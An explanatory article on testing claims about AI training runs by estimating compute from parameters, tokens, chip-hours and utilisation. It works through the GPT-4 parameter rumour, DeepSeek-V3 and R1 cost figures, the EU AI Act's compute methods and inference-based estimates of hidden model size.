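# Testing claims about how an AI model was trained by adding up time, compute and data

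## What a training run uses up and what arithmetic about it can show

A training run is one continuous process of fitting an AI model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to data, ending in a saved result. For a large language model, the run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers, their rivals and governments make claims about these runs, such as that one cost very little (as with the budget DeepSeek stated for its V3 model), that a team finished in a few weeks, that a model is a copy of a competitor's, or that a run stayed under a legal threshold. Outsiders can seldom inspect the run, but they can work out what chips, time, data and access to other models a claim would have required, and compare that with what the developer could have had.

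Published documents rarely give enough detail to check these claims. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 openly released models and model groups. Only two met the standard for reporting the compute used in final training, and only two met the standard for reporting the length of development. Some of the rest gave chip-hours or a compute budget, but with too little detail about the method or training stage. Documents for closed models may give none of these figures. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

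### The quantities

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, are a fraction of the total. All the parameters take up memory, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active ones.

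Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and its successor, the H100, reaches about 990 trillion. Analysts often convert mixed hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed, so 25,000 A100s count as about 7,900 H100-equivalents. No training run reaches peak speed, and the share of it that a run does reach is called utilisation.

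Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour and skills. According to the research institute Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Post-training has since grown, and so has distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. When a developer can reach the teacher only through its provider, the natural unit to count is the exchange, which consists of one request and its reply.

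Most public estimates cover only the final run, the one that produced the released model, and leave out experiments, failed runs and salaries. This is because researchers generally report compute only for the final run, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains. There is also no agreed rule on what the total should include, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), so two correct figures for the same model can be very different.

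A model's loss is its average error in predicting text, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or compute. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The constant c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, and aC^b is the reducible loss.

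### Two ways to count the same compute

An outsider can reach a run's training compute from the model or from the machines:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

The 6 in the operation count is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes 2, because the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass works out how to change the weights. For each layer, it computes the gradient with respect to the weights, to update them, and the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, to carry the error back to the previous layer. Computing each gradient takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4. Generating text needs only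 the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) stated the rule early on, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same reasoning, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still applies the factor of 6. We can test the rule on the original transformer of 2017, for which Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, layer by layer. The model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% too high. But about 62 million of those parameters are in lookup tables, which convert tokens into numbers without doing any arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, within 3% of the detailed count. In large models, these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

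The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on a code-writing model, puts this at an extra 6SdL FLOP per token, where S is the length of the passage, d the width of the network and L the number of layers. A standard dense transformer has about 12Ld² parameters, so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the rule's estimate. At a width of 8,192, that is 8% for passages of 8,192 tokens and 133% for passages of 131,072 tokens, where the rule misses more than half of the compute. Because the rule understates what a run needed, a claimed compute budget that falls short of its estimate would fall even further short with attention included.

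The hardware count is simpler but depends on an assumed utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. OpenAI stated that iGPT-L, one version of its ImageGPT model, took about 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, Epoch AI gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 30% is the weakest part of this estimate. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and because parts fail. Epoch AI puts utilisation in large distributed runs at 30–50%, though its analysis of what drives compute growth had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. For training spread over many chips, the highest rate listed in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* is 62%, for a Google system.

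Compute estimates can be off by a factor of two. Some software counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, while chip makers count them as two. An H100 is also twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so an outsider who does not know which number format was used cannot be sure of the peak speed.

Regulators use the same two methods. According to PPC Land, the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach to estimating training compute, and the total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining.

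Because both formulas describe the same quantity, an outsider can set them equal and solve for whichever value is missing. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would supply in 35 days. If the developer claimed to have trained it in a week on those chips, utilisation would have to be 200%, so the claim would be false.

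### Refuting and confirming

That last result is a feasibility bound, which is the most that available resources allow or the least that a claim requires. If the inputs are right, a claim that breaks the bound is false, but meeting the bound shows only that the claim is possible. For example, a developer who could have trained a model in 35 days may have taken 90, or may have trained something else.

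Meeting a bound can still be evidence for a claim, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. The ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its odds after the result is known.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and then applies a demanding check, which 80% of true claims pass but only 10% of false ones do. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises the probability that the claim is true to 89%. If the check is so lenient that 99.9% of true claims and 90% of false ones pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises the probability only to 53%, a change hardly worth reporting.

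Failing the lenient check is stronger evidence against a claim than failing the demanding one. A claim that fails the lenient check has a 1% chance of being true, while one that fails the demanding check still has an 18% chance, because a fifth of true claims fail it too. An investigator who wants to refute a claim should therefore make every assumption in its favour (high utilisation, few tokens, the largest plausible cluster) and see whether it still fails. Supporting a claim requires precise inputs, which outsiders usually lack.

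### Three standing loopholes

Even a generous bound can fail a true claim, and there are three usual reasons.

The developer may have reused a base model. If a run starts from parameters that an earlier run produced, whether the developer's own or an openly released model's, it needs only enough resources for the additional training, so a minimum calculated for training from scratch is too high. Epoch AI's database includes the compute of pretrained base models in a model's total. This is sensible for measuring what went into the model, but the total can far exceed the compute its last developer used.

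Work on a model may have begun before the date it was made public. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023), but training ended in August 2022, according to the system card in OpenAI's report. Using the release date as the end of training would therefore give an error of about seven months.

The developer may also have had resources nobody knew of, such as rented chips or a partner's data centre. Estimates are uncertain even for well-studied clusters. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, Epoch AI used satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. The high ends of those ranges give 4.6 times as many chip-days as the low ends.

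A refutation is only as strong as the case against all three.

### The 100-trillion-parameter rumour

In the months before GPT-4 came out, millions of people saw posts claiming that it would have 100 trillion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The number goes back to an August 2021 Wired article by Will Knight, *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. The article was about the chip company Cerebras, which had just announced hardware for networks of up to 120 trillion connections. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told Knight, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters," and added that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman was passing on second-hand information about a model that did not yet exist, and his company was selling machines for models of that size.

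The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, a later apology, describes how its writer turned Feldman's remark into a September 2021 article that stated the figure as fact in its headline and drew 100,000 views. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied the number at an online meetup soon afterwards, and the writer published a correction in April 2022. The pictures spread anyway, especially after ChatGPT appeared that November. Altman later called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview that Futurism quoted.

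Arithmetic could have refuted the rumour without Altman. Suppose the model had 100 trillion parameters, was dense like GPT-3, and was trained on only one trillion tokens, an implausibly small one token for every hundred parameters. Training would take 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all. GPT-4's cluster reportedly had about 25,000 A100s. At 35% utilisation these deliver 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the run would last seven years.

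| Training tokens | A100 chips | Utilisation | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 25,000 | 35% | 7.0 years |
| 1 trillion | 20,000 | 35% | 8.7 years |
| 1 trillion | 25,000 | 100% | 2.4 years |
| 13 trillion | 25,000 | 35% | 91 years |

The chip count for GPT-4 comes from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, not from OpenAI. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, put the detailed figures behind a paywall. A repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives them as about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% utilisation, for a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* adds a figure of about 13 trillion tokens. A year later, in the same newsletter, Patel and Nishball (2024) gave a lower count of about 20,000 chips in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, with the same compute and duration.

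The original figures agree with one another, since those chips, days and utilisation rates multiply out to between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This check is easy to pass, because anyone compiling such a list could have calculated one figure from the others. The 20,000-chip version is also consistent, at a utilisation of 40–44%. Epoch AI rates its own estimate for GPT-4 "Speculative", meaning that it could be off by a factor of 31 either way. The rumoured model's 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 28 times the reported compute, just inside that margin. With 13 trillion tokens, it would need about 360 times the reported compute, which is more than any reasonable doubt about the leak could explain.

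The loopholes do not make the rumour plausible either. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could have supplied only a small fraction of a model nearly 600 times its size. A seven-year run ending in August 2022 would have started in 2015, before anyone had published the transformer design that GPT-4 uses. Even at 100% utilisation, the run would have needed 29 months, and only 27 passed between the GPT-3 paper and the end of GPT-4's training. Finishing in 100 days on hidden hardware would have taken about 640,000 A100s. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* described a cluster of 100,000 as feasible for the largest technology companies, at a cost of a few billion dollars.

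This calculation assumes a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model with 100 trillion parameters in total, of which under 4% were active, could have trained on a trillion tokens within the reported compute. Patel and Wong described GPT-4 as sparse, so ruling out this possibility requires a check on memory. According to The Decoder's account of the leak, GPT-4 ran for users on clusters of 128 chips. With 80 gigabytes per chip, the most an A100 comes with, such a cluster holds about 10 trillion parameters at one byte each, a tenth of the rumoured 100 trillion. Patel and Nishball put the true total at 1.8 trillion.

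## Checking a stated training budget: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, an AI developer based in Hangzhou, China, released its V3 model in December 2024. It reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. CTV News later recalled that investors around the world then sold technology shares, fearing for the dominance of leaders such as Nvidia. Some critics accused DeepSeek of hiding the true cost.

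The dollar figure is the number of GPU hours multiplied by a price, so the hours are the claim to test. DeepSeek published enough about V3 for outsiders to calculate its training compute from both the model and the hardware.

### Counting V3's compute twice

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the operation count is:

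6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 H800s, or about 180,000 chip-hours. At that rate, pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or 54 days. The remaining chip-hours in the total, about 124,000, went to later stages.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, explain that Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The speed of the arithmetic that matters for training stayed the same, so the 16-bit peak is still about 990 trillion FLOP per second:

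2.66 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed

Dividing the first count by the second gives a utilisation of 35%, which is within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers normal for large runs. At 30–50% utilisation, training V3 would take between 1.8 and 3.1 million chip-hours and cost $3.7 million to $6.2 million at DeepSeek's price. The stated budget is towards the top of that range. The hard minimum, with chips running at their full 8-bit speed without a pause, is about 460,000 hours, less than a fifth of what DeepSeek reported.

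How much this match proves depends on who supplied the inputs. Outsiders can verify the parameter count, because DeepSeek released the model. Epoch AI worked it out from the published configuration. The experts, 256 in each of 58 layers, hold about 653 billion parameters in total, and each token passes through only eight experts per layer. Outsiders have to trust DeepSeek for the token count and the hours, and a company that wanted to mislead could choose numbers that agree.

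A large understatement would be hard to hide, though. If the true budget had been ten times the stated one, DeepSeek would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens or run its chips at 3.5% utilisation. That token count is about four times the largest in the European Commission's worked examples, and such low utilisation would be strange for engineers who later published detailed work on efficiency. This check would not detect an understatement of 20% or 30%.

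### Comparing V3 with other runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful comparison because it is a dense model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts its training at 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. Training on about 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies 33% utilisation.

V3 took about an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours because it needed about an eleventh of the arithmetic. Each chip did nearly the same amount of work per hour in both runs, so DeepSeek's claim does not require unusually productive hardware. The saving came from activating only 37 billion parameters per token. Some doubters were suspicious that a model trained with so little compute could perform so well. Epoch AI answered that V3 had a better design than Meta's models, and noted that Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and did worse on benchmarks.

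*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists training figures for other models, two of which are worth checking the same way. Apertus-70B is a dense model trained on H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Gemma-SEA-LION-9B is a version of Google's Gemma adapted to South-East Asian languages.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Chip-hours | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 16-bit peak |
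|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.84 million | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| Gemma-SEA-LION-9B | 9 billion | 200 billion | 1,350 | 1.1 × 10²² | 225% |

The last row is impossible, because utilisation would be 112% even measured against the 8-bit peak. The most likely explanation is that the 200 billion tokens belong to the continued pretraining, and the 1,350 hours to a short final stage that taught the model to follow instructions. A failed check often means that two figures describe different things, and an investigator should rule out that innocent explanation before alleging anything worse.

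Price assumptions vary much more than estimates of chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3 and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 million chip-hours and a cost of $2.9 million. The predicted hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's total, but the predicted cost is about half of DeepSeek's figure because it assumes about $1.16 per chip-hour instead of $2.

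### What shifts the answer

DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is about 1,980 trillion FLOP per second. Utilisation is 17% of that peak. Epoch AI got 23% from the same hours because it assumed a slower version of the H800, which plugs into a standard expansion slot and peaks at about 1,500 trillion. Zhao and colleagues later wrote that the cluster used the faster version. The mistake did not affect Epoch AI's conclusion that the budget was plausible. Epoch AI wrote that, if anything, the mystery was why the run had been so expensive, and the corrected figure makes that slightly harder to explain.

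The rule of 6 gives 222 billion FLOP per token for V3, while Zhao and colleagues give 250 billion for passages of 4,096 tokens. The difference is attention, which the rule leaves out. Zhao and colleagues report 432 trillion FLOP per second per chip when they count attention between all pairs of tokens, and 385 trillion when they count only attention to earlier tokens, which is half the pairs. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per chip per second, so the gap of 47 trillion between the two speeds works out to about 30 billion FLOP per token for half the pairs. The 250 billion figure includes attention for half the pairs, and subtracting that leaves 220 billion, almost exactly what the rule predicts.

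Counting attention therefore raises V3's estimated utilisation for the same run from 35% to 39%, or to 44% if the count includes all the pairs. The correction given earlier for standard dense transformers, S/(12d), would add only 5% to V3's compute count, while attention actually adds about 13%. That correction is unreliable for models with unusual attention designs, such as V3.

V3 is a sparse model, and the easiest way to get it badly wrong is to use its total parameters instead of its active ones. With all 671 billion parameters, the operation count becomes 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training in DeepSeek's stated hours would require an impossible utilisation of 628%. A careless investigator would then wrongly reject the claim.

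Sparse models also make it harder to keep chips busy, because the experts are on different chips and each token's data has to be sent to them. Epoch AI estimated that sending V3's tokens to their experts could take 11 days over the links between servers, and that with sending the results back and the backward pass included, communication alone could take longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by moving data while the chips were calculating. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues' timings show that chips were idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step while they waited for work from other parts of the model.

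**Restarts.** Zhao and colleagues warn that one failed chip or server can force a costly restart of a long run. The 2.66 million hours include no allowance for restarts, since they are 180,000 hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens at the measured rate of 272.8 billion a day takes 54 days, which also leaves out any time for restarts. If DeepSeek lost a tenth of its cluster time to failures, the actual cost was about $0.6 million higher.

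Other developers seem to count differently. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported about 258,048 H800-hours for one stage of training its M1 model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. That equals 512 chips for 24 hours a day over 21 days, so the figure appears to include every hour of the three weeks, whether or not the chips were working.

### Reinforcement learning and the cost of R1

The MiniMax stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to each question, good answers receive a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the reward. The rule of 6 does not fit this kind of training because the model spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, which uses the chips inefficiently, and it may generate far more text than it learns from.

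In January 2025 DeepSeek had not said how much compute R1 took beyond V3, so Epoch AI had to estimate it from the training method. It assumed 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, and an average answer of 4,000 tokens, which makes about 2.1 trillion tokens. For each token, it allowed 4 FLOP per active parameter for generating the text, twice the usual number because V3's attention needs a lot of compute during generation, and another 4 for the backward pass. The result was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. A second phase of reinforcement learning might have doubled the cost, while smaller batches might have halved it, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for all of R1's training beyond V3.

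DeepSeek later disclosed the figures in an updated version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, took 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same chips. Creating the data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each. Epoch AI's estimate was 3.4 times this total, which is reasonably close given that Epoch AI had to guess the batch size.

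But Epoch AI may have made two much larger errors, in batch size and utilisation, that partly cancelled out. For a smaller model of 32 billion parameters trained in a similar way, the R1 paper gives 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536, 128 times as many. If R1-Zero used the smaller batch and Epoch AI's other assumptions were right, its training needed only about 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the chips ran at about 1.3% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI had dismissed a utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic.

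This also limits what an outsider can infer from chip-hours alone. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours but no token count for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 5 billion active parameters. At 35% utilisation, those hours would be enough to train on 87 trillion tokens. It is at least as likely that OpenAI trained on far fewer tokens and either spent much of the time on reinforcement learning or ran the chips well below 35% utilisation.

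### The European Commission's two methods

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. Developers therefore have to estimate their own compute and document their assumptions. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow any method that is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The hardware-based and architecture-based approaches in the guidelines' annex are the same two counts applied to V3 above, except that a developer can measure its utilisation and an outsider has to assume it. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format, so training in 8-bit does not lower the total.

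For V3's pretraining, the rule of 6 gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including attention raises this to 3.7 × 10²⁴, or to 4.1 × 10²⁴ if all pairs of tokens are counted. The highest figure is 26% above the lowest, which is within the Commission's margin, and all three are well below the threshold. The Commission's architecture-based formula, which it offers only for some dense models, uses the total number of parameters. Applying it to V3 would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model at six times the threshold.

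The annex also uses the wrong test for when the compute used by attention can be ignored. A footnote treats it as negligible if a model's parameters greatly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its input. Every modern language model meets this condition, since parameters run to billions and a twelfth of even a million tokens is about 83,000. The footnote should compare a twelfth of the number of tokens with the width of the network, as the fraction S/(12d) shows.

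One of the Commission's examples shows why it is worth estimating compute both ways. Its "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the architecture-based formula, the model would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times the 36 trillion that is the highest count elsewhere in the annex. With 36 trillion tokens, utilisation would have been only 16%. Either the chips worked far less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or some of the hours went to other work. A more ordinary error in utilisation also matters, because replacing 50% with V3's 35% lowers any hardware-based estimate by 30%, the entire permitted margin.

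For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines also require a developer to count the compute behind any existing parameters it starts from, so R1's total includes V3's pretraining. The developer must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It may leave out failed experiments, exploratory research, safety tests and the training of any teacher model used for distillation. The legal total is therefore much closer to the compute used in a final run than to the compute used to develop a model.

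### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek wrote that its stated costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out earlier research and small-scale experiments on the design, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned that "the cited numbers are not yet true", but a later update added DeepSeek's caveat and explained that the criticism was mostly about the public's reaction.

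Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the "$6M" headline wrong in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, and likened it to presenting one part of a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and they put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Those sums depend on their estimate of DeepSeek's chip fleet. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. The $1.6 billion is an estimate for the whole shared fleet, so it can't be compared directly with the $5.6 million stated for training V3.

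Renting and owning give very different totals even for the 2,048 chips that trained V3. In a comparison of network designs, Zhao and colleagues estimate that a network for 2,048 chips costs about $9 million, excluding the chips themselves, which is more than the whole stated training budget. The $2 rent spreads such costs over the hardware's useful life, so V3's budget includes only about two months' share.

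Patel and colleagues also suggested that DeepSeek had withheld R1's compute because the figure would reveal more chips than its public statements had implied. The later disclosure does not support this. R1 used 512 chips at a time, a quarter of V3's cluster, although DeepSeek is again the only source.

The $294,000 figure caused a new confusion. CTV News reported that DeepSeek "spent US$294,000 on training its R1 model", much less than the figures for US rivals. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. A developer starting without V3 would have to pay for both, a total of about $5.9 million. The $294,000 figure also leaves out the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with A100 chips.

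In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, raised a different objection in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek had obtained by distilling US models, but they did not estimate that cost.

The omitted cost can be roughly estimated from R1's fine-tuning data, which consisted of about 805,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. OpenAI was charging $60 per million output tokens for o1, its leading reasoning model at the time. At that price, buying every token in the set would have cost about $260,000, roughly 5% of V3's stated budget. Discarded answers would add to the bill, but it would take a great many of them to raise the estimate substantially. The omission becomes very large only if the "true cost" includes what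 US companies spent on developing the teacher models, which is reasonable to ask about but is not a cost that DeepSeek paid.

NSA, CISA and FBI name GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but both came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may mean the updated models that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but the $5.6 million refers to the original V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, came out early enough to have been used for the original models.

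DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining data contained only ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. It acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. This statement covers only pretraining, so it does not rule out distillation in the later stages.

None of the cost figures in the dispute contradicts another, because they measure different things:

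| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek | V3's official training, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour |
| $294,000 | DeepSeek | Training R1-Zero and R1 from V3's base model, at the same rent |
| More than $500 million | Patel and colleagues | Hardware bought over DeepSeek's history |
| $1.6 billion, plus $944 million | Patel and colleagues | All servers and their operation, for every use |
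| No figure | NSA, CISA and FBI | Data obtained from US companies' models |

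## Estimating a hidden model's size from its speed and price

Outsiders could check DeepSeek-V3's budget because DeepSeek released the model, which revealed its number of active parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold that number for their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate the number of training operations (6 × active parameters × training tokens). But any customer can see how fast a model generates text and what it costs per token, and both depend partly on the model's size.

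### The memory-bandwidth limit

To generate a token, chips have to move every active parameter from memory into the circuits that do the arithmetic. Each token depends on the one before, so the chips repeat this reading for every token. Their memory bandwidth, the number of bytes they can read per second, therefore limits how large a model can be at a given speed:

most active parameters = memory bandwidth ÷ (tokens per second × bytes per parameter)

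We can test this limit on Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the makers of a program for running models, K3 writes 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each chip can read 8 trillion bytes per second, so the 16 chips can read about 1.08 trillion bytes in the time K3 takes to write one token. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the limit is about 2.2 trillion active parameters, 21 times the true number.

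Part of this gap comes from the number format. K3 uses 4-bit numbers only for the experts it selects for each token. The configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* implies that the 16 experts selected in each layer total about 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion, mostly in the attention layers, stay in a larger format. If they take 16 bits each, generating a token requires reading about 135 gigabytes, an average of 1.3 bytes per parameter. This lowers the limit to about 830 billion parameters, which is still eight times too high.

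The rest of the gap is time the chips spend on other things, such as exchanging intermediate results. vLLM also ran K3 on 8 chips and got 111 tokens per second. Doubling the number of chips raised the speed by only 6%, but would have doubled it if reading memory took up all the time.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated these losses by fitting a formula to 111 test runs of an earlier model, Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips achieved 30% of their memory bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays. K3 takes 8.5 milliseconds per token on 16 chips, which leaves 3.5 for reading. At 30% of full bandwidth that is enough for 133 gigabytes, almost exactly the amount calculated from K3's design. The close match is partly luck, because the same method gives only 77 gigabytes for the run on 8 chips. An outsider would also have to guess the number format:

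| Assumed format | Active parameters, from the 8-chip speed | Active parameters, from the 16-chip speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 154 billion | 267 billion |
| 8-bit | 77 billion | 133 billion |
| 16-bit | 38 billion | 67 billion |

The highest of these estimates is seven times the lowest, even though vLLM disclosed the type and number of chips. Providers of closed models rarely disclose either.

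### Batching and speculative decoding

Providers normally process many users' requests together, which is called batching. The chips read the weights once per step and use them for the whole batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all the weights. The bandwidth limit then applies to the model's total parameters instead of its active ones.

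The chips must also read each user's cache, which holds the model's stored results for earlier tokens in the conversation. For Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters in 4-bit format, Epoch AI counts 500 gigabytes of weights read per step, plus about 0.28 gigabytes of cache for each user with 8,500 tokens of text. On a rack of 72 GB200 chips, adding users raises total output up to about 870 users, beyond which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, this happens at only 130 users.

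The upper limit on a closed model's total size can be too high to be useful. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured Claude Opus 4.5 running at about 50 to 54 tokens per second on three providers. A rack of 72 GB300 chips generating 50 tokens per second for each user could read 11.5 trillion bytes per step. That would allow 11.5 trillion parameters in 8-bit format or 23 trillion in 4-bit, far more than any estimate for an Opus model discussed below.

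Speculative decoding loosens the limit further. A small draft model generates several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions, so one reading of the weights can produce several tokens. This raised K3's speed on 16 chips from 118 to 370 tokens per second. An investigator who saw only the higher speed and assumed one token per pass would calculate a 4-bit limit of about 690 billion active parameters instead of 2.2 trillion. Both limits are above K3's true size, but in a more efficient system this mistake could make a true claim look impossible.

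To be safe, an investigator should multiply the limit by the most tokens one pass could produce. With vLLM's settings that is eight, because the draft model proposes seven and the main model adds one. If a model runs faster on predictable text, its provider may be using speculative decoding, because the draft model guesses such text more accurately. With K3, vLLM reports about 4.73 accepted tokens per step for coding and 2.61 for creative writing.

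### Delays before the first token

Before it starts writing, a model processes the whole prompt in parallel. For long prompts, arithmetic limits the speed of this stage. Each token requires about 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus the computation for attention, so the delay before the first token gives a second clue to the model's size.

In September 2026, Epoch AI measured this delay for several OpenAI and Anthropic models. For Claude Opus 5, a straight-line fit gives about 22 seconds for each additional million tokens of prompt. A GB300 chip peaks at about 5,000 trillion FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 60% utilisation, one chip could process a million tokens in 22 seconds if the model had about 33 billion active parameters. Opus 5 could therefore have about 260 billion active parameters if Anthropic splits each prompt across 8 such chips, or about 2.4 trillion if it uses all 72 in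 a rack, so the delay does not determine the model's size unless the number of chips is known.

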